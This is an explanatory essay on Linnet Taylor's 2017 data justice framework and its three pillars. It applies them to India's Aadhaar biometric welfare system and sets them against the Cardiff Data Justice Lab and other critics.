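# Linnet Taylor's "What is data justice?" (2017) and its three pillars

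## The problem the article addressed

"What is data justice? The case for connecting digital rights and freedoms globally" is a 2017 article in the journal *Big Data & Society* by Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Taylor defined data justice as "fairness in the way people are made visible, represented and treated" through the digital data they produce. She argued that a world full of such data needs this idea much as the rule of law needs an idea of justice, and she proposed three pillars for an international version of it: visibility, engagement with technology, and non-discrimination. This account is based on the article's abstract, Taylor's later statements and published summaries by other scholars.

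Datafication turns people's behaviour, movements and characteristics into digital data that others can analyse and act on. Much of this data is a by-product. For example, a phone company records calls and top-ups to run its network and bill customers, but those records also show where people travel and roughly what they spend. Taylor argued in 2017 that the agencies promoting a "data revolution" had treated it as a technical matter. They had gained the power to sort people and intervene in their lives without connecting that power to any agenda of social justice. Data-driven discrimination was advancing about as fast as the technology, while awareness of it lagged behind.

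### Being counted and being watched

Taylor trained in development studies, which covers poverty and economic change in lower-income countries, and did doctoral fieldwork in Ghana. In the interview *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), she traced the idea of data justice to a conflict between development studies and surveillance studies, whose scholars examine how states and companies monitor people.

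Mobile phones became widespread in lower-income countries around 2005, while internet access was also growing. Researchers could now study the behaviour, politics or economic circumstances of people in a poor country without going there. Network operators and large technology companies entered development work, with their own assumptions about poverty and mobility. Many development scholars and practitioners welcomed these changes because phone data offered a way to count people who were missing from official records. Many people in these countries have no birth or land registration and no formal banking or credit, and their political voices often go unheard. A government that does not know who lives in a district will struggle to plan a clinic there.

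Surveillance scholars saw the same development differently. They thought greater visibility would let whoever held the data know far more about people than people knew about the holder, which allows manipulation and exploitation. But they had worked mainly on high-income countries, where monitoring technology was most sophisticated, so the two literatures had little overlap. Taylor insisted that both were describing the same act. She told Richterich and Abend that counting poor people in order to serve them is surveillance, and that surveillance usually comes to serve control, though it need not. Anyone who dislikes the US National Security Agency collecting their data for their own protection should be wary of recommending the equivalent for people in poverty.

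The same database can help people get welfare and expose their records to commercial use. India's Aadhaar system, the world's largest biometric population database, was the subject of a supreme court case that ended in 2018, a year after Taylor's article. Taylor recounts in *Global Data Justice*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the court barred companies from requesting details from records the government had gathered to provide welfare and representation, but let the database stand. Many people were losing welfare entitlements because they had no official registration, and the judges thought this more unfair than the trade in people's records.

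The Rohingya are a harder case because registration itself harmed them, even though identity cards seem an obvious remedy for stateless people, who lack any recognised identity. Taylor and Mukiri-Smith, in an essay also titled *Global Data Justice*, describe how Myanmar forced Rohingya people to take cards that classified them as noncitizens. Those who fled to Bangladesh then encountered the UN refugee agency's biometric cards, which they believed served the same function and made it possible to send them back on terms other than their own.

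The new data often does not record what policymakers want to know, so analysts infer it from a proxy that the data does record. Taylor's examples in the interview include inferring poverty from purchases of phone airtime, gender from mobile phone traces and the integration of refugees from their movements. Small top-ups may well correlate with low income, but analysts can only learn how often the inference is right by comparing it with known incomes, and Taylor wants them to do so before anyone bases policy on the result. But she also cites work that claimed to identify undocumented workers from their phone traces. Little of what happens to undocumented people after they are identified benefits them, so a more accurate method could do them more harm than a poor one.

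Better counting is also limited by uneven data. People in wealthy cities produce data all day, and the city and the state collect more about them, while people in lower-income places have simpler devices and sparser administrative records. A poverty map drawn from phone data tends to miss people without phones. Even projects designed to help the uncounted can leave them relatively worse off. Richard Heeks, a professor of development informatics at Manchester, reported on the Global Development Institute's blog that data initiatives in slum communities had improved services for residents, but that outside organisations had gained more because they were better able to access, use and control the new data. He judged that relative inequality had probably risen, but acknowledged that qualitative research could not measure this exactly.

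### The proposals Taylor built on

Others had called for a theory of justice for data before Taylor. In *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a literature review from the Alan Turing Institute in London, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) count three separate proposals between 2014 and 2016 and credit Taylor with bringing them together. One, by Dencik, Hintz and Cable, grew out of research on activists and surveillance. Another dealt with open data, and the third with development.

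In "From open data to information justice" (2014), Jeffrey Alan Johnson argued that the open data movement, which wants data sources to be as widely available as possible, could make injustice worse. The people who construct a dataset build existing social privilege into it, and once it is open, a company can do far more with it than an ordinary citizen can. Johnson also argued that databases have a disciplining effect. In *Data justice* (2022), Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero explain that this effect works through norms, because the way someone collects and structures data pressures people to fit that structure. If a land register has no place for a customary tenancy, officials who rely on it will act as though the tenancy did not exist.

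Something close to this happened in India, in a case that Johnson described in a later article. A programme to digitise land records entirely left out the claims of the lowest classes, who lost historic tenancies to groups better able to support a claim within the process that the data system defined. Johnson (2018), in *Open Data, Big Data, and Just Data*, drew the principle "injustice in, injustice out" for data in general. His 2014 article aimed to show that a theory of information justice was necessary and only sketched what one might look like.

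Two years later Heeks and Renken, in *Data Justice For Development* (2016), sorted the existing views into three, which Heeks explained in a short summary:

- Instrumental data justice is fair use. Owning or handling data is neither just nor unjust in itself, and only the purpose counts.
- Procedural data justice is fair handling, which requires that citizens consent to the way others process data about them.
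- Distributive data justice concerns who has which data. A version framed as rights covers privacy, access, control and representation.

These views can lead to different judgments of the same case. Suppose a health ministry obtains phone location records without asking subscribers and uses them to contain an epidemic. The ministry has probably acted justly on the instrumental view, but it has not on the procedural view. On the distributive view, it also matters whether the affected districts can access the data themselves.

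Heeks and Renken thought all three paid too little attention to social structure, which helps determine who holds data. Heeks added that the mainstream views neglect people's own choices and treat people as producers of data but seldom as users. The 2016 paper proposed several remedies. One was the capabilities approach, which Heeks thought might accommodate all the views within a single framework. Taylor adopted this approach.

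The capabilities approach, developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, holds that justice concerns what people can actually do and be, such as being healthy, educated or politically recognised. A legal right is not enough if its holder cannot use it. For example, someone who is entitled to welfare but cannot prove their identity lacks the capability to claim it. Leslie and colleagues report that Taylor followed Heeks and Renken in calling for an "ecosystemic approach on capabilities". *Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for software developers, describes the aim as creating the material conditions in which people can realise their potential and live freely.

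The approach is attractive for Taylor's problem because it judges being counted and being left alone by the same standard. Registration that gets a child into school adds to what the child can do, while registration that helps the police find an undocumented worker reduces what the worker can do. Political theorists would call the first a matter of positive rights, or claims to be given something, and the second a matter of negative rights, or claims to be left alone. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists reconciling the two among the aims of the project Taylor launched after the article. Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019) finds a similar distinction in the article between data rights, the power to engage better with data, and data freedoms, the power to choose how.

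Even with a common scale, someone must decide how to weigh a database that adds to some capabilities and reduces others. For this, Taylor turns to Sen's idea of public reasoning, in which people work out through open discussion what they need to thrive. Applied to data, this means asking people what they need from data and representation, finding out how far current rules provide it, and debating the result with those affected. People cannot easily reason about a market they cannot see, and Taylor accepts this difficulty. She told Richterich and Abend that the data market is opaque to ordinary people by design. She supports teaching people about data so that they can take part in the debate, but objects to using such teaching to make them responsible for practices that regulators have failed to control.

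### From a global market to global principles

The word "globally" in the article's title reflects an argument that Taylor set out most fully in the interview. People all over the world use the same kinds of phones, apps and online shops, and firms trade and combine the resulting data across borders. The market for that data is therefore global, though researchers know almost nothing about its size or workings. But law is mostly national, and governments try to regulate data as if it stayed where people produced it.

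Many countries have adopted data protection statutes on the European model, which give individuals rights over data about them and set duties for those who process it. Taylor argues that countries often adopt these statutes where protections for privacy and against discrimination are limited, as are the means of enforcing them. She expects much of this regulation to be "fairly toothless" and of little use against data brokers operating in several countries. The OECD's *Primer on data and social justice* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the dominant approaches grew out of European and North American norms and do not reflect the variety of experience elsewhere. Taylor still considers national rules necessary, though insufficient, and finds it encouraging that lower-income countries are passing them, because even a weak statute can bring out what people want.

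Taylor concludes from this that thinking about data governance has to move to the global level. Her conclusion is sound if it means that countries must coordinate, but less secure if it means that they should share principles of justice. States could agree on whose courts hear a complaint, or on when a company may send records abroad, and still disagree about what privacy is for. In her article for Communications of the ACM, Taylor compares an unregulated data market to climate change, since both affect everyone. But a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is released, while Taylor observes in the same article that what is fair or innocuous in one place may be harmful in another. WhatsApp helps parents share car journeys, and it has also facilitated ethnic violence in India and Myanmar. Taylor writes that Nigeria, India and the United States will each have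 their own idea of what it is good or necessary to do with data, and will apply even a common template differently.

The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whose work Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero apply to data, offers a stronger reason for going beyond national principles. Theories of justice usually assume a bounded political community whose members can make claims on one another. But when data crosses borders, decisions made in one country can affect people in another. If an analyst in another country studies a refugee's phone traces, the refugee has no vote there and may have little standing in the host country either. Even with good national principles in both countries, the refugee could have nobody to complain to. This supports giving outsiders a claim across borders, but leaves open what the claim should contain.

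Taylor treats the content of data justice as something to find out. In her Global Data Justice project, which the European Research Council funded from 2018 to 2023, researchers took the three pillars as hypotheses and looked for common concerns through fieldwork. They concentrated on what Taylor calls "moments of truth", when people notice that nobody is governing data adequately. Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance were one such moment in richer countries, and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the use of personal data in elections was another. People in different regions may talk about privacy or autonomy in very different terms, but if researchers can establish what they talk about at such moments, and when, the overlap could serve as a reference point for global rules. The original plan was to follow the fieldwork with debates in nine locations about whatever the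 researchers had found in common.

According to CORDIS's *Global data justice in the era of big data*, the team studied biometric systems and mobile finance in Kenya, policymakers and companies in Singapore, and standard-setting in the humanitarian sector. It also ran browser tests in more than 50 countries to see which trackers load on domestic websites, a first step towards measuring the market whose size Taylor had called unknown. Two countries and one sector are a narrow base for claims about what people everywhere care about. The team also assumed from the start that the world urgently needs an overarching framework. One of the project's stated aims was to assess the case for such a framework, but the fieldwork was better suited to finding out what it should contain than to testing whether it is needed.

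The method also depends on people being free to object. *The politics of data justice* (2025) points out that scholars of data justice have said little about what participation means under authoritarian rule. Taylor remarked in 2019 that China's Social Credit System, a set of schemes for monitoring and rating conduct, seemed from reports at the time to cause much more anxiety in the West than in China. That could reflect a difference in values, or it could mean that Chinese citizens had less room to complain. A researcher who waits for a public moment of truth would have trouble telling which.

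## The three pillars and what each demands

Each of Taylor's pillars joins a positive claim with a negative one. The article's abstract prints the first two as "(in)visibility" and "(dis)engagement with technology", because Taylor wants people to be able to have either. *Data Justice in Practice* lists two elements under each pillar:

| Pillar | Positive claim | Negative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Access to representation | Informational privacy |
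| Engagement with technology | A share in data's benefits | Autonomy in technology choices |
| Non-discrimination | Ability to challenge bias | Protection from discrimination |

The division into positive and negative rights follows the abstract, where Taylor describes the pillars as integrating both. In *Socializing Data Value* (2021), Taylor's project colleagues de Souza and Martin similarly pair each freedom with a protection. The division is clear for visibility but less so for non-discrimination.

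### Visibility

Access to representation means those who plan clinics or distribute food know that a person exists and what that person needs. Informational privacy means the person has some control over who else knows. Taylor writes that visibility should work for people and not against them, and that people should know about it and be able to withdraw from it to avoid exploitation.

Representation and privacy conflict because the same record that represents someone can also expose them. Taylor points out that a database used to deliver welfare to poor people could also help companies target them as consumers, political parties target them as voters, or officials single out transgender people or people with HIV for exclusion.

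In her interview with Richterich and Abend, Taylor proposed two conditions: people should be visible when this is reasonable under the social contract and when it benefits them. A company's wish to extract value from their everyday lives does not count as a reason. The two conditions usually lead to the same conclusion, as with a child's vaccination record, but not for someone who hides income from the tax office. De Souza and Martin write that people should have privacy when visibility is against their interests, which would protect the tax evader if taken literally. Whether someone should be visible therefore has to depend mostly on the social contract, and Taylor leaves its terms to public debate.

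### Engagement with technology

Under the second pillar, people should share in the benefits of data and choose which technologies they use, if any. Taylor told Richterich and Abend that access should be more equal, but that nobody should have to go online to function as a citizen. For example, she said schools and the police should not be able to demand that she communicate with them through WhatsApp or Facebook, because those services would pass her data to private companies, which might exploit it. More generally, she argued that if people cannot choose whether to deal with an institution, their dealings with it should not involve the commercial sale of their data.

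The rule does not cover every case that worries her. A government could comply by building its own app and selling nothing, but people without smartphones would still be shut out. Taylor's ACM article covers them with a broader principle, that exercising citizenship should not depend on having a smartphone or a connection. She also gives two examples of people who, in her view, are used by technology more than they use it: someone who has to use social media to get a national identity document, and someone who has to give biometrics to a private company to register for asylum.

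The two elements conflict when the benefits of data depend on almost everyone taking part, as they often do. Suppose a health service moves its appointments to an app and could pay for more nurses by closing its phone line. Keeping the line open protects patients who refuse the app, but gives up some of the benefit. The service could also keep the line and answer it slowly, leaving patients free to refuse the app but making them wait longer if they do. Taylor's principle rules out closing the line, but it is less clear how good the alternative has to be.

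### Non-discrimination

The third pillar includes the ability to challenge bias, which means finding out that a data-driven decision was unfair and contesting it. It also includes protection, which means someone prevents the unfair decision. Taylor argues in the ACM article that transparency is not enough because it leaves people to defend themselves against profiling, and that authorities with the power to regulate data should protect them proactively.

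Protection from discrimination is a negative claim against a lender, who only has to refrain from discriminating, but a positive claim against a government, which has to write rules and pay inspectors. Government protection does little when the government itself discriminates, as Myanmar's did in classifying the Rohingya. People then need the means to challenge that discrimination, which are hardest to obtain under such a government.

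Richterich and Abend asked Taylor how much training data justice requires, since recognising bias or deciding when to be visible takes knowledge that many people lack. The worry is that a framework that depends on such knowledge would mainly serve the well educated. Taylor partly agreed. She cited the educator Paulo Freire, who thought education was fundamental to emancipation because it lets people articulate their own choices. But she also said that data literacy is "being much abused" to shift responsibility onto users. People who fill in a census form have to trust the state to use it well, but using a social network takes far more trust, because companies may separate the data from any recognisable identity and trade it. Taylor added that the governments responsible for regulating such practices may have approved them.

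Her reply is convincing about protection, since nobody needs skill to benefit from a ban, but less so about challenging bias, which somebody still has to notice and prove. In the ACM article, Taylor also assigns the duty of preventing discrimination to individuals as well as governments. The best way to reconcile this with her reply is to let organisations supply the skill. Data Smart Schools treats data justice as a collective concern for which individuals are not ultimately responsible. The Aadhaar case fits that description, since activists took the database to court and nobody expected welfare recipients to audit it themselves.

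### Data protection and the social contract

Taylor writes in the abstract that the pillars challenge the basis of current data protection regulations because they combine positive and negative rights. These regulations offer little to someone with no birth registration, who under the first pillar has a claim to be counted. An organisation could also follow every rule on consent and security while collecting data it should not collect. Taylor told Richterich and Abend that people often frame a complaint as a data protection issue when they are really asking whether the state may legitimately make its citizens visible.

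The contrast is only partial, because data protection law usually also lets people see and correct their records, which is a positive claim. Taylor calls the law a centrally important tool. Part of her complaint is that policymakers give most of their attention to how it helps markets work, rather than how it protects people from harm. She thought the G20 proposed to discuss data protection because of the size of the data market, not out of concern about unequal power. She also compares remedying one harm at a time to whack-a-mole, and wants researchers to use individual cases to work out general limits.

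Taylor's argument about the social contract starts from an older exchange, in which people knowingly gave the state administrative data and the state was supposed to use it for their benefit. Now that companies are also involved, people often supply data without noticing and can no longer predict how it will be used. She concludes that the new arrangement does not have the same legitimacy or reciprocity. Companies have also begun to shape policy. For example, the European Commission's Big Data for Migration initiative asks commercial firms for ideas about what might count as migration statistics, and she expects those statistics to shape migration policy.

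This is why Taylor rejects the growing assumption that being visible through data is part of the social contract. She does not object to a census as such, but people who agree to be counted by the state have not thereby agreed to let a phone company sell data about their movements. She thinks societies can either reject the three-way arrangement or govern it by limiting what companies may do in public functions. She believed India's supreme court had started to set such limits.

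### Aadhaar through the three pillars

Aadhaar gives each person a 12-digit number linked to ten fingerprints and an iris scan. According to Seminar's *Seeing the poor*, the programme started collecting data in 2009 as a voluntary entitlement. About 90 per cent of the population had enrolled by 2018. A 2016 act let governments require the number from anyone claiming a subsidy. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India ruled on the act in *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) & Anr. v. Union of India* (2018). According to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary, *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*, Justice Sikri wrote for three judges who upheld most of the act, and Justice Bhushan concurred. Justice Chandrachud dissented and found the whole act unconstitutional.

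Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das (2019) studied how poor people encountered the database in ration shops in the southern state of Karnataka. These shops sell subsidised rice and other staples under India's largest food security scheme. Between April and August 2018, just before the judgment, Masiero and Das interviewed 42 people, including recipients, shop owners and shop workers, in and around Bangalore and in the rural Kolar district. In each shop, a recipient places a finger on a scanner connected to a laptop, which retrieves the person's identity from Aadhaar and their entitlement from the food database. Masiero and Das identified three forms of injustice, which they called legal, design-related and informational. They quote Taylor's definition of data justice but do not sort their findings by her pillars, so the links below between the findings and the pillars are not theirs.

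**Visibility.** The majority judges described nearly the same conflict as the first pillar does. They set informational privacy against a decent standard of living, and noted that both belonged to the same person. They upheld the act because they thought it collected minimal information and empowered marginalised people by giving them an identity and access to welfare.

The judges also disagreed about what the database revealed. The majority accepted that the agency running it did not learn where or why someone had used their number, and that records stayed in separate silos. Chandrachud's dissent held that officials could trace locations through internet addresses, and that a number entered in every database linked those databases, so that someone could reconstruct a person's life from them. Even the majority cut how long the agency could keep records of each use, from more than five years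 to six months.

Recipients themselves seldom raised privacy. Many were surprised when Masiero and Das asked how they felt about registering, and several said that such concerns mattered little compared with the need for food. One woman in Bangalore was unsure what happened to her data and did not mind as long as she got her ration.

**Engagement with technology.** The legal injustice that Masiero and Das found concerns autonomy. One shop worker said he could not serve an unregistered person even if he knew them. The right to food had come to depend on joining a biometric database, so people were in effect trading data for rations. The majority judges acknowledged that enrolment was voluntary in law but practically compulsory for anyone who wanted benefits. They let people who had enrolled before the act refuse consent and leave, but noted that those who needed a subsidy would need the number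 anyway, so in practice only people who could manage without welfare were free to refuse. The court did make an exception for children, who could prove their identity with other documents, which suggests an alternative was feasible.

Taylor connects the judgment to this pillar through the companies that could demand access to welfare records. She quotes a warning that combining biometric data with SIM cards gravely threatens privacy and autonomy, but she attributes it to the court when it comes from Chandrachud's dissent. The other four judges also rejected the order linking phones to Aadhaar, on the narrower ground that it was a departmental circular with no law behind it. Their reasoning leaves parliament free to try again with a statute, which the courts could then review.

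The majority's ruling on section 57 of the act supports Taylor better. That section let companies check people's identities through Aadhaar under a private contract, and the court struck this part down because it would enable commercial exploitation of personal information. The judges prohibited this use by contract and kept the welfare database, so they did not have to choose between the two. Taylor's ACM article instead presents them as finding that the benefits to poor people outweighed the commercial use.

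The informational injustice affects the positive half of the pillar, because it is hard for people to claim a share in a system's benefits without knowing what the system is for. The central government planned to combine Aadhaar with bank accounts and mobile phones, and eventually to replace rations with cash. None of the recipients Masiero and Das interviewed knew of the plan, and all preferred rations. A woman in Kolar said the men in her house would spend the money on drink.

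**Non-discrimination.** Welfare schemes can err by giving benefits to people who are not entitled to them or by refusing people who are. Masiero and Das cite estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of the scheme's goods never reached the poor. Shop owners told them that the scanners had made it much harder to sell rations illegally. But Masiero and Das judged that the design did more to prevent theft than to help people whom the scanners failed to recognise. The scanners failed particularly often with elderly people and with farm and construction workers, probably because age and manual labour wear down fingerprints. One man whose wife was away had to buy food on credit at an ordinary shop. Protection from discrimination should cover these failures because they fell disproportionately on labourers, even though nobody had written a rule against them.

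The majority judges gave exclusion little weight. They cited the agency's claim that its biometrics were 99.76 per cent accurate, and refused to invalidate the programme over "the unproven plea of exclusion of some". A failure rate of 0.24 per cent would mean almost three million failures if applied to 1.2 billion people, and the average does not show how many of those would be among manual workers. Bhushan added that the act did not allow officials to refuse benefits because a scan had failed, and that nothing before the court showed that failures to receive benefits had increased. Chandrachud relied on the government's own economic survey, among other evidence, and held that people's rights cannot depend on probabilities. Masiero and Das cannot establish how common exclusion was from 42 interviews in one state, but they do show how differently a ration shop could work from the law as Bhushan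 read it.

Challenging a failure was also difficult. A recipient in Kolar knew of an office that would send someone to verify him, but this took time, so he relied on a relative's fingerprint instead. Under section 47 of the act, only the agency or someone it had authorised could bring a criminal complaint about misuse of data. Bhushan defended this as a way to discourage frivolous cases and see prosecutions through, but people whose data the agency had mishandled needed its cooperation to prosecute. The majority recommended letting victims file complaints themselves, and Chandrachud held that the section violated their right to a remedy.

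### No rule for ranking the pillars

Some of these conflicts have practical solutions. The court showed that a state can keep a welfare database while limiting what companies do with it, and ration shops could accept a paper card when a scan fails. But paper cards might make it easier to claim with a false identity, which Aadhaar was supposed to prevent. Improving recognition for labourers might mean collecting more biometric data, which would reduce discrimination but also privacy. Taylor's framework identifies the claims on each side but does not rank them.

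The judges had the same difficulty. Chandrachud wrote that "One right cannot be taken away at the behest of the other", and found that the state had not shown that a less intrusive method would fail. Bhushan also denied that either the right to food or the right to privacy takes precedence over the other, but he upheld the act. The two judges reached opposite conclusions, and either could have expressed his in Taylor's terms.

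Taylor acknowledges that researchers lack good answers about how to weigh privacy and autonomy against food and shelter, among other questions. She would have people work out the balance through public debate, but the result depends on which options they get to debate. Recipients who must enrol or go hungry will enrol, though many might choose a paper card over a fingerprint if they had the option.

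De Souza and Martin suggest a partial remedy from international law, which has a few peremptory norms. These are prohibitions that hold in all circumstances, such as those on genocide and torture. They ask whether data governance could have similar "bright lines". A ban on selling welfare records, for instance, would apply even if the benefits of a sale seemed to outweigh the harms, but it would not settle whether a state may require a fingerprint in exchange for rice.

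## The Cardiff Data Justice Lab and critics of the framework

Taylor began with people missing from official records, while researchers at Cardiff University came to data justice through people the police were already watching. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the US National Security Agency and its British counterpart, GCHQ, collected communications data in bulk. Campaigners responded mostly with encryption tools, lawsuits and calls for stronger data protection. In *Towards data justice?*, Dencik, Hintz and Cable (2016) investigated whether activists with other causes had joined them.

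Dencik and her co-authors interviewed 11 activists in Britain between March and June 2015, for about an hour each. The interviewees came from groups such as Greenpeace, the Trades Union Congress, the Campaign Against Arms Trade, the Muslim Council of Wales and the housing group ACORN. The researchers looked for groups that were often at odds with the state, and found most of them through existing contacts. They left out digital rights specialists and anyone who ran a group's technical systems.

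The leaks surprised few interviewees, since British police had a history of infiltrating activist groups. Only Greenpeace had overhauled its communications as a direct result. Most others did not routinely use encryption. Some lacked the time or skill, while others felt secrecy did not suit an open and lawful movement. They needed Facebook and similar services to reach people, but were careful about what they wrote there. They also left campaigning on surveillance to specialists. An anti-fracking activist was fairly sure the police had access to the group's planning software, but still said, "I don't think it's for us to campaign on surveillance."

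The researchers interviewed only eleven people, drawn largely from their own contacts, so the interviews cannot show how common these attitudes were. They do show how activists can expect surveillance, change their behaviour because of it and still regard it as somebody else's issue. Dencik and colleagues proposed data justice as a way to close this gap. They defined it as the implications of data-driven processes for the pursuit of social and economic justice. They placed these processes at the core of "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for an economy in which firms profit from predicting and modifying behaviour. A union that accepted this definition would treat data as part of workers' rights, and an anti-poverty group would treat it as part of welfare. The definition gives activists a reason to take up the subject, but unlike Taylor's, it does not describe what fair treatment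 would be.

### The Lab and its 2019 special issue

Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré ran the Data Justice Lab at Cardiff. In 2017 Redden and Jessica Brand published a record of harms caused by uses of data systems. The Lab saw it as a way to draw attention to the politics behind such systems and the settings in which organisations use them. Such a record is useful to campaigners because people can agree that a system has harmed someone without first agreeing on what a just system would look like.

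In May 2018 the Lab held a conference on data justice that drew over 200 scholars, activists and professionals. Eight of the papers appeared the following year in a special issue of *Information, Communication & Society*, including Masiero and Das's study of ration shops. The four Cardiff researchers introduced the issue in *Exploring Data Justice* (2019). One of the Lab's aims was to move beyond a debate centred on the United States, but Leslie and colleagues later judged that the first wave of data justice research was still mainly Anglo-European.

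Two of the other papers illustrate why the Lab put so much weight on politics. In both cases, a good design or good data achieved little without power over what happened next. Sora Park and Justine Humphry studied Nadia, a virtual assistant that Australia's disability insurance agency developed with users. They found that implementation could undermine this effort at inclusion. Dorothy Kidd traced how Indigenous communities have made their own maps since the 1970s to contest resource extraction on their land. She found that mapping was effective when communities tied it to long-term political organising, but not on its own.

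### Principles for governing data, or a critique of power

The Cardiff researchers placed Taylor's article among new attempts to set out principles for data governance. They mostly used data justice differently, as a critique of existing power and a basis for political mobilisation. In *Exploring Data Justice*, they wrote that the phrase could seem like an oxymoron because data is so central to contemporary capitalism and to inequalities of power. They argued that aiming for "just data" might, at best, legitimise and strengthen unjust structures that people need to overturn first.

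Suppose a welfare agency uses a database to find reasons to stop people's benefits. Someone applying Taylor's pillars could ask whether claimants know about the database, whether it fails some groups more than others and whether claimants can contest a decision. The Cardiff researchers would rather start with the benefit cuts themselves. If the agency fixed the problems raised by the first set of questions, it could present the system as fair, and opponents of the cuts might find the system harder to attack.

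The Cardiff researchers also gave the case for reform. People can use an ideal of data justice to identify where a particular setting needs to change and to seek those changes, starting from what is already possible. They left open whether anyone could ever separate data infrastructures from current injustice. The case for reform is strongest for people who cannot wait. A labourer whose fingerprint scan fails in a ration shop benefits from a paper card now, even if the card makes an unequal welfare system look more acceptable.

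Taylor and the Cardiff group also differ about how change happens. Taylor told Richterich and Abend that "naming and shaming is not the objective". She wanted a dialogue that included technology developers, policymakers and the people affected by data practices. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero start from the view that the burdens of datafication fall overwhelmingly on poor and marginalised people, and they challenge who gets to take part at all. Taylor accepts that companies that profit from an opaque market have little reason to join a dialogue unless someone pushes them, and says that pressure has to come from civil society, law, activism and academia.

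Taylor and Dencik wrote *Constructing commercial data ethics* together in 2020. According to Dencik's *'Rescuing' data justice?* (2025), they argued that data ethics in the technology sector tends to leave out questions about what role companies play in society, whom they serve and how their services affect people collectively. Taylor therefore shared Dencik's wariness of ethics principles and checklists that companies can follow without reconsidering their business.

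Nancy Fraser calls justice "abnormal" when people disagree about what they can claim, who can claim it and how to settle the dispute. Taylor's pillars mostly concern the "what". She answers the "who" by going beyond national borders and the "how" by appealing to public reasoning. The remaining Cardiff objection is mainly about the "how", because existing inequalities also affect who gets heard when people reason in public.

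### Whether to start with data

Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas of the London School of Economics used Fraser's terms somewhat differently, matching the "what" to unfair distribution of resources, the "who" to disrespect for social groups and the "how" to exclusion from political decisions. In *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019), they argued that technology contributes to these injustices but is not at their centre. They criticised the whole field of data justice for making technology too central. They named Taylor as one example, for proposing freedoms that would let people take part in governing data, but they also counted the 2016 Cardiff article among the field's founding texts.

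Between August 2017 and March 2018, they interviewed 30 representatives of 28 European civil society organisations. They added broader questions about technology, data and discrimination because their four pilot interviewees did not recognise the term "algorithmic discrimination". Groups working with Roma, migrants, poor people and LGBTQ people talked about police violence, hate speech and unequal access to services, and mentioned data as one part of these problems. Digital rights groups talked about everyone's privacy, and one interviewee saw no mandate to speak out against racism.

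Dencik and colleagues had found a similar division in Britain and wanted to bridge it. Gangadharan and Niklas thought the anti-poverty and minority rights groups already had a better approach, since they cared about a technology when it affected the people they served. Their sample limits how widely this conclusion applies. The interviewees worked for established organisations, none of them in southern Europe, and almost all spoke before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which may explain some of their lack of interest in algorithms.

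Several of the interviewees' examples closely fit Taylor's first pillar, because the groups they described wanted visibility in some settings and protection from it in others. One interviewee said that Muslims and people of African descent were pressing for more data collection because others ignored their realities. Others described how Swedish police had expanded a local register of Roma to cover the whole country, and how migrants in Britain avoided healthcare after the health service agreed to share data with the Home Office.

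The criticism is more convincing in a case from Poland. An online form for enrolling children in kindergarten required a national identity number, which some migrant children did not have. A mother who went to the kindergarten instead and spoke broken Polish would hear, "Ah… you are not from Poland?" Changing the form would fix the online problem but not this reaction. Taylor does say that problems with data are entangled with social change, but her project is to find limits on the use of data in general. That is a reasonable task for a theory of data governance, but better governance would not remedy the prejudice this mother faced.

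### Discrimination and harm to groups

Anna Lauren Hoffmann's *Where fairness fails* (2019) examines American anti-discrimination law and the computer science that resembles it. The paper does not cite Taylor, but it identifies three limits of this approach, all relevant to the third pillar.

The law focuses on a blameworthy person and a narrow chain of cause and effect. Hoffmann argued that engineers often replace the "bad actor" with bad data or a bad algorithm and leave the surrounding conditions unchanged. Taylor objects to fixing harms one at a time for a similar reason. But a person who uses the third pillar to challenge a decision will usually have to show what went wrong in it, and so will face the difficulty Hoffmann describes.

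The law also tends to consider one characteristic at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that American courts compared Black women's claims with the experience of Black men or of white women, and rejected claims that matched neither. Similarly, a fingerprint scanner might pass separate tests on women and on manual workers, yet fail too often for women who do manual work. Testing more combinations would help, but Hoffmann adds that institutions create and rank the categories. Taylor's concern with representation is more useful here than her third pillar. Myanmar harmed the Rohingya by assigning them to a category, and a card that recorded the category accurately would have harmed them just as much.

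Finally, Hoffmann criticizes lawyers and computer scientists for concentrating on distributing rights, opportunities and resources. They overlook the conditions people need to use these goods, such as wheelchair access to a building, and injuries to dignity that money cannot repair. Taylor largely avoids this problem, because the capabilities approach addresses those conditions and her definition of data justice includes how others represent people.

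Taylor's framework is weaker when harm comes through other people's data. Dencik argues in *'Rescuing' data justice?* that the main European responses to datafication treat injustice as something that happens to individuals and that individual rights should address. She draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that producing data creates relations between people and affects whole populations. For example, a phone subscriber might withdraw from a database that infers poverty from small top-ups. A company with a million other subscribers' records could still classify her district as poor, and lenders could then avoid the district, making it harder for her to get a loan.

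Taylor was aware of this. She told Richterich and Abend that humanitarian organisations were working on "group risk", and she asked what should happen when analysts use data to sort groups or remove the names from it. These were among the questions she said researchers could not yet answer well. Protection from discrimination could extend to groups, since a regulator could forbid lenders to avoid the district, no matter who had withdrawn. But privacy and autonomy, as Taylor describes them, still apply mostly to individuals.

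Dencik proposes collective control instead. She cites research showing that workplaces are better equipped to deal with such problems when they have works councils or when the law gives employees a say in company decisions, as in Germany and Sweden. A single warehouse worker who refuses tracking may lose their job, but a works council can refuse on behalf of everyone. Taylor's second pillar would support the worker's refusal but does not provide for a council.

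### Markets and public power

Dencik also objects to how European institutions fit justice into their efforts to build a market. She criticises policymakers, technology companies and parts of civil society, and cites Taylor only as her co-author on data ethics. She argues that EU policy promotes a market in data and AI while correcting some of its risks. Impact assessments and attempts to remove bias from algorithms can make a system look legitimate and encourage further investment in it. Companies can also close ethics teams that get in the way of profits.

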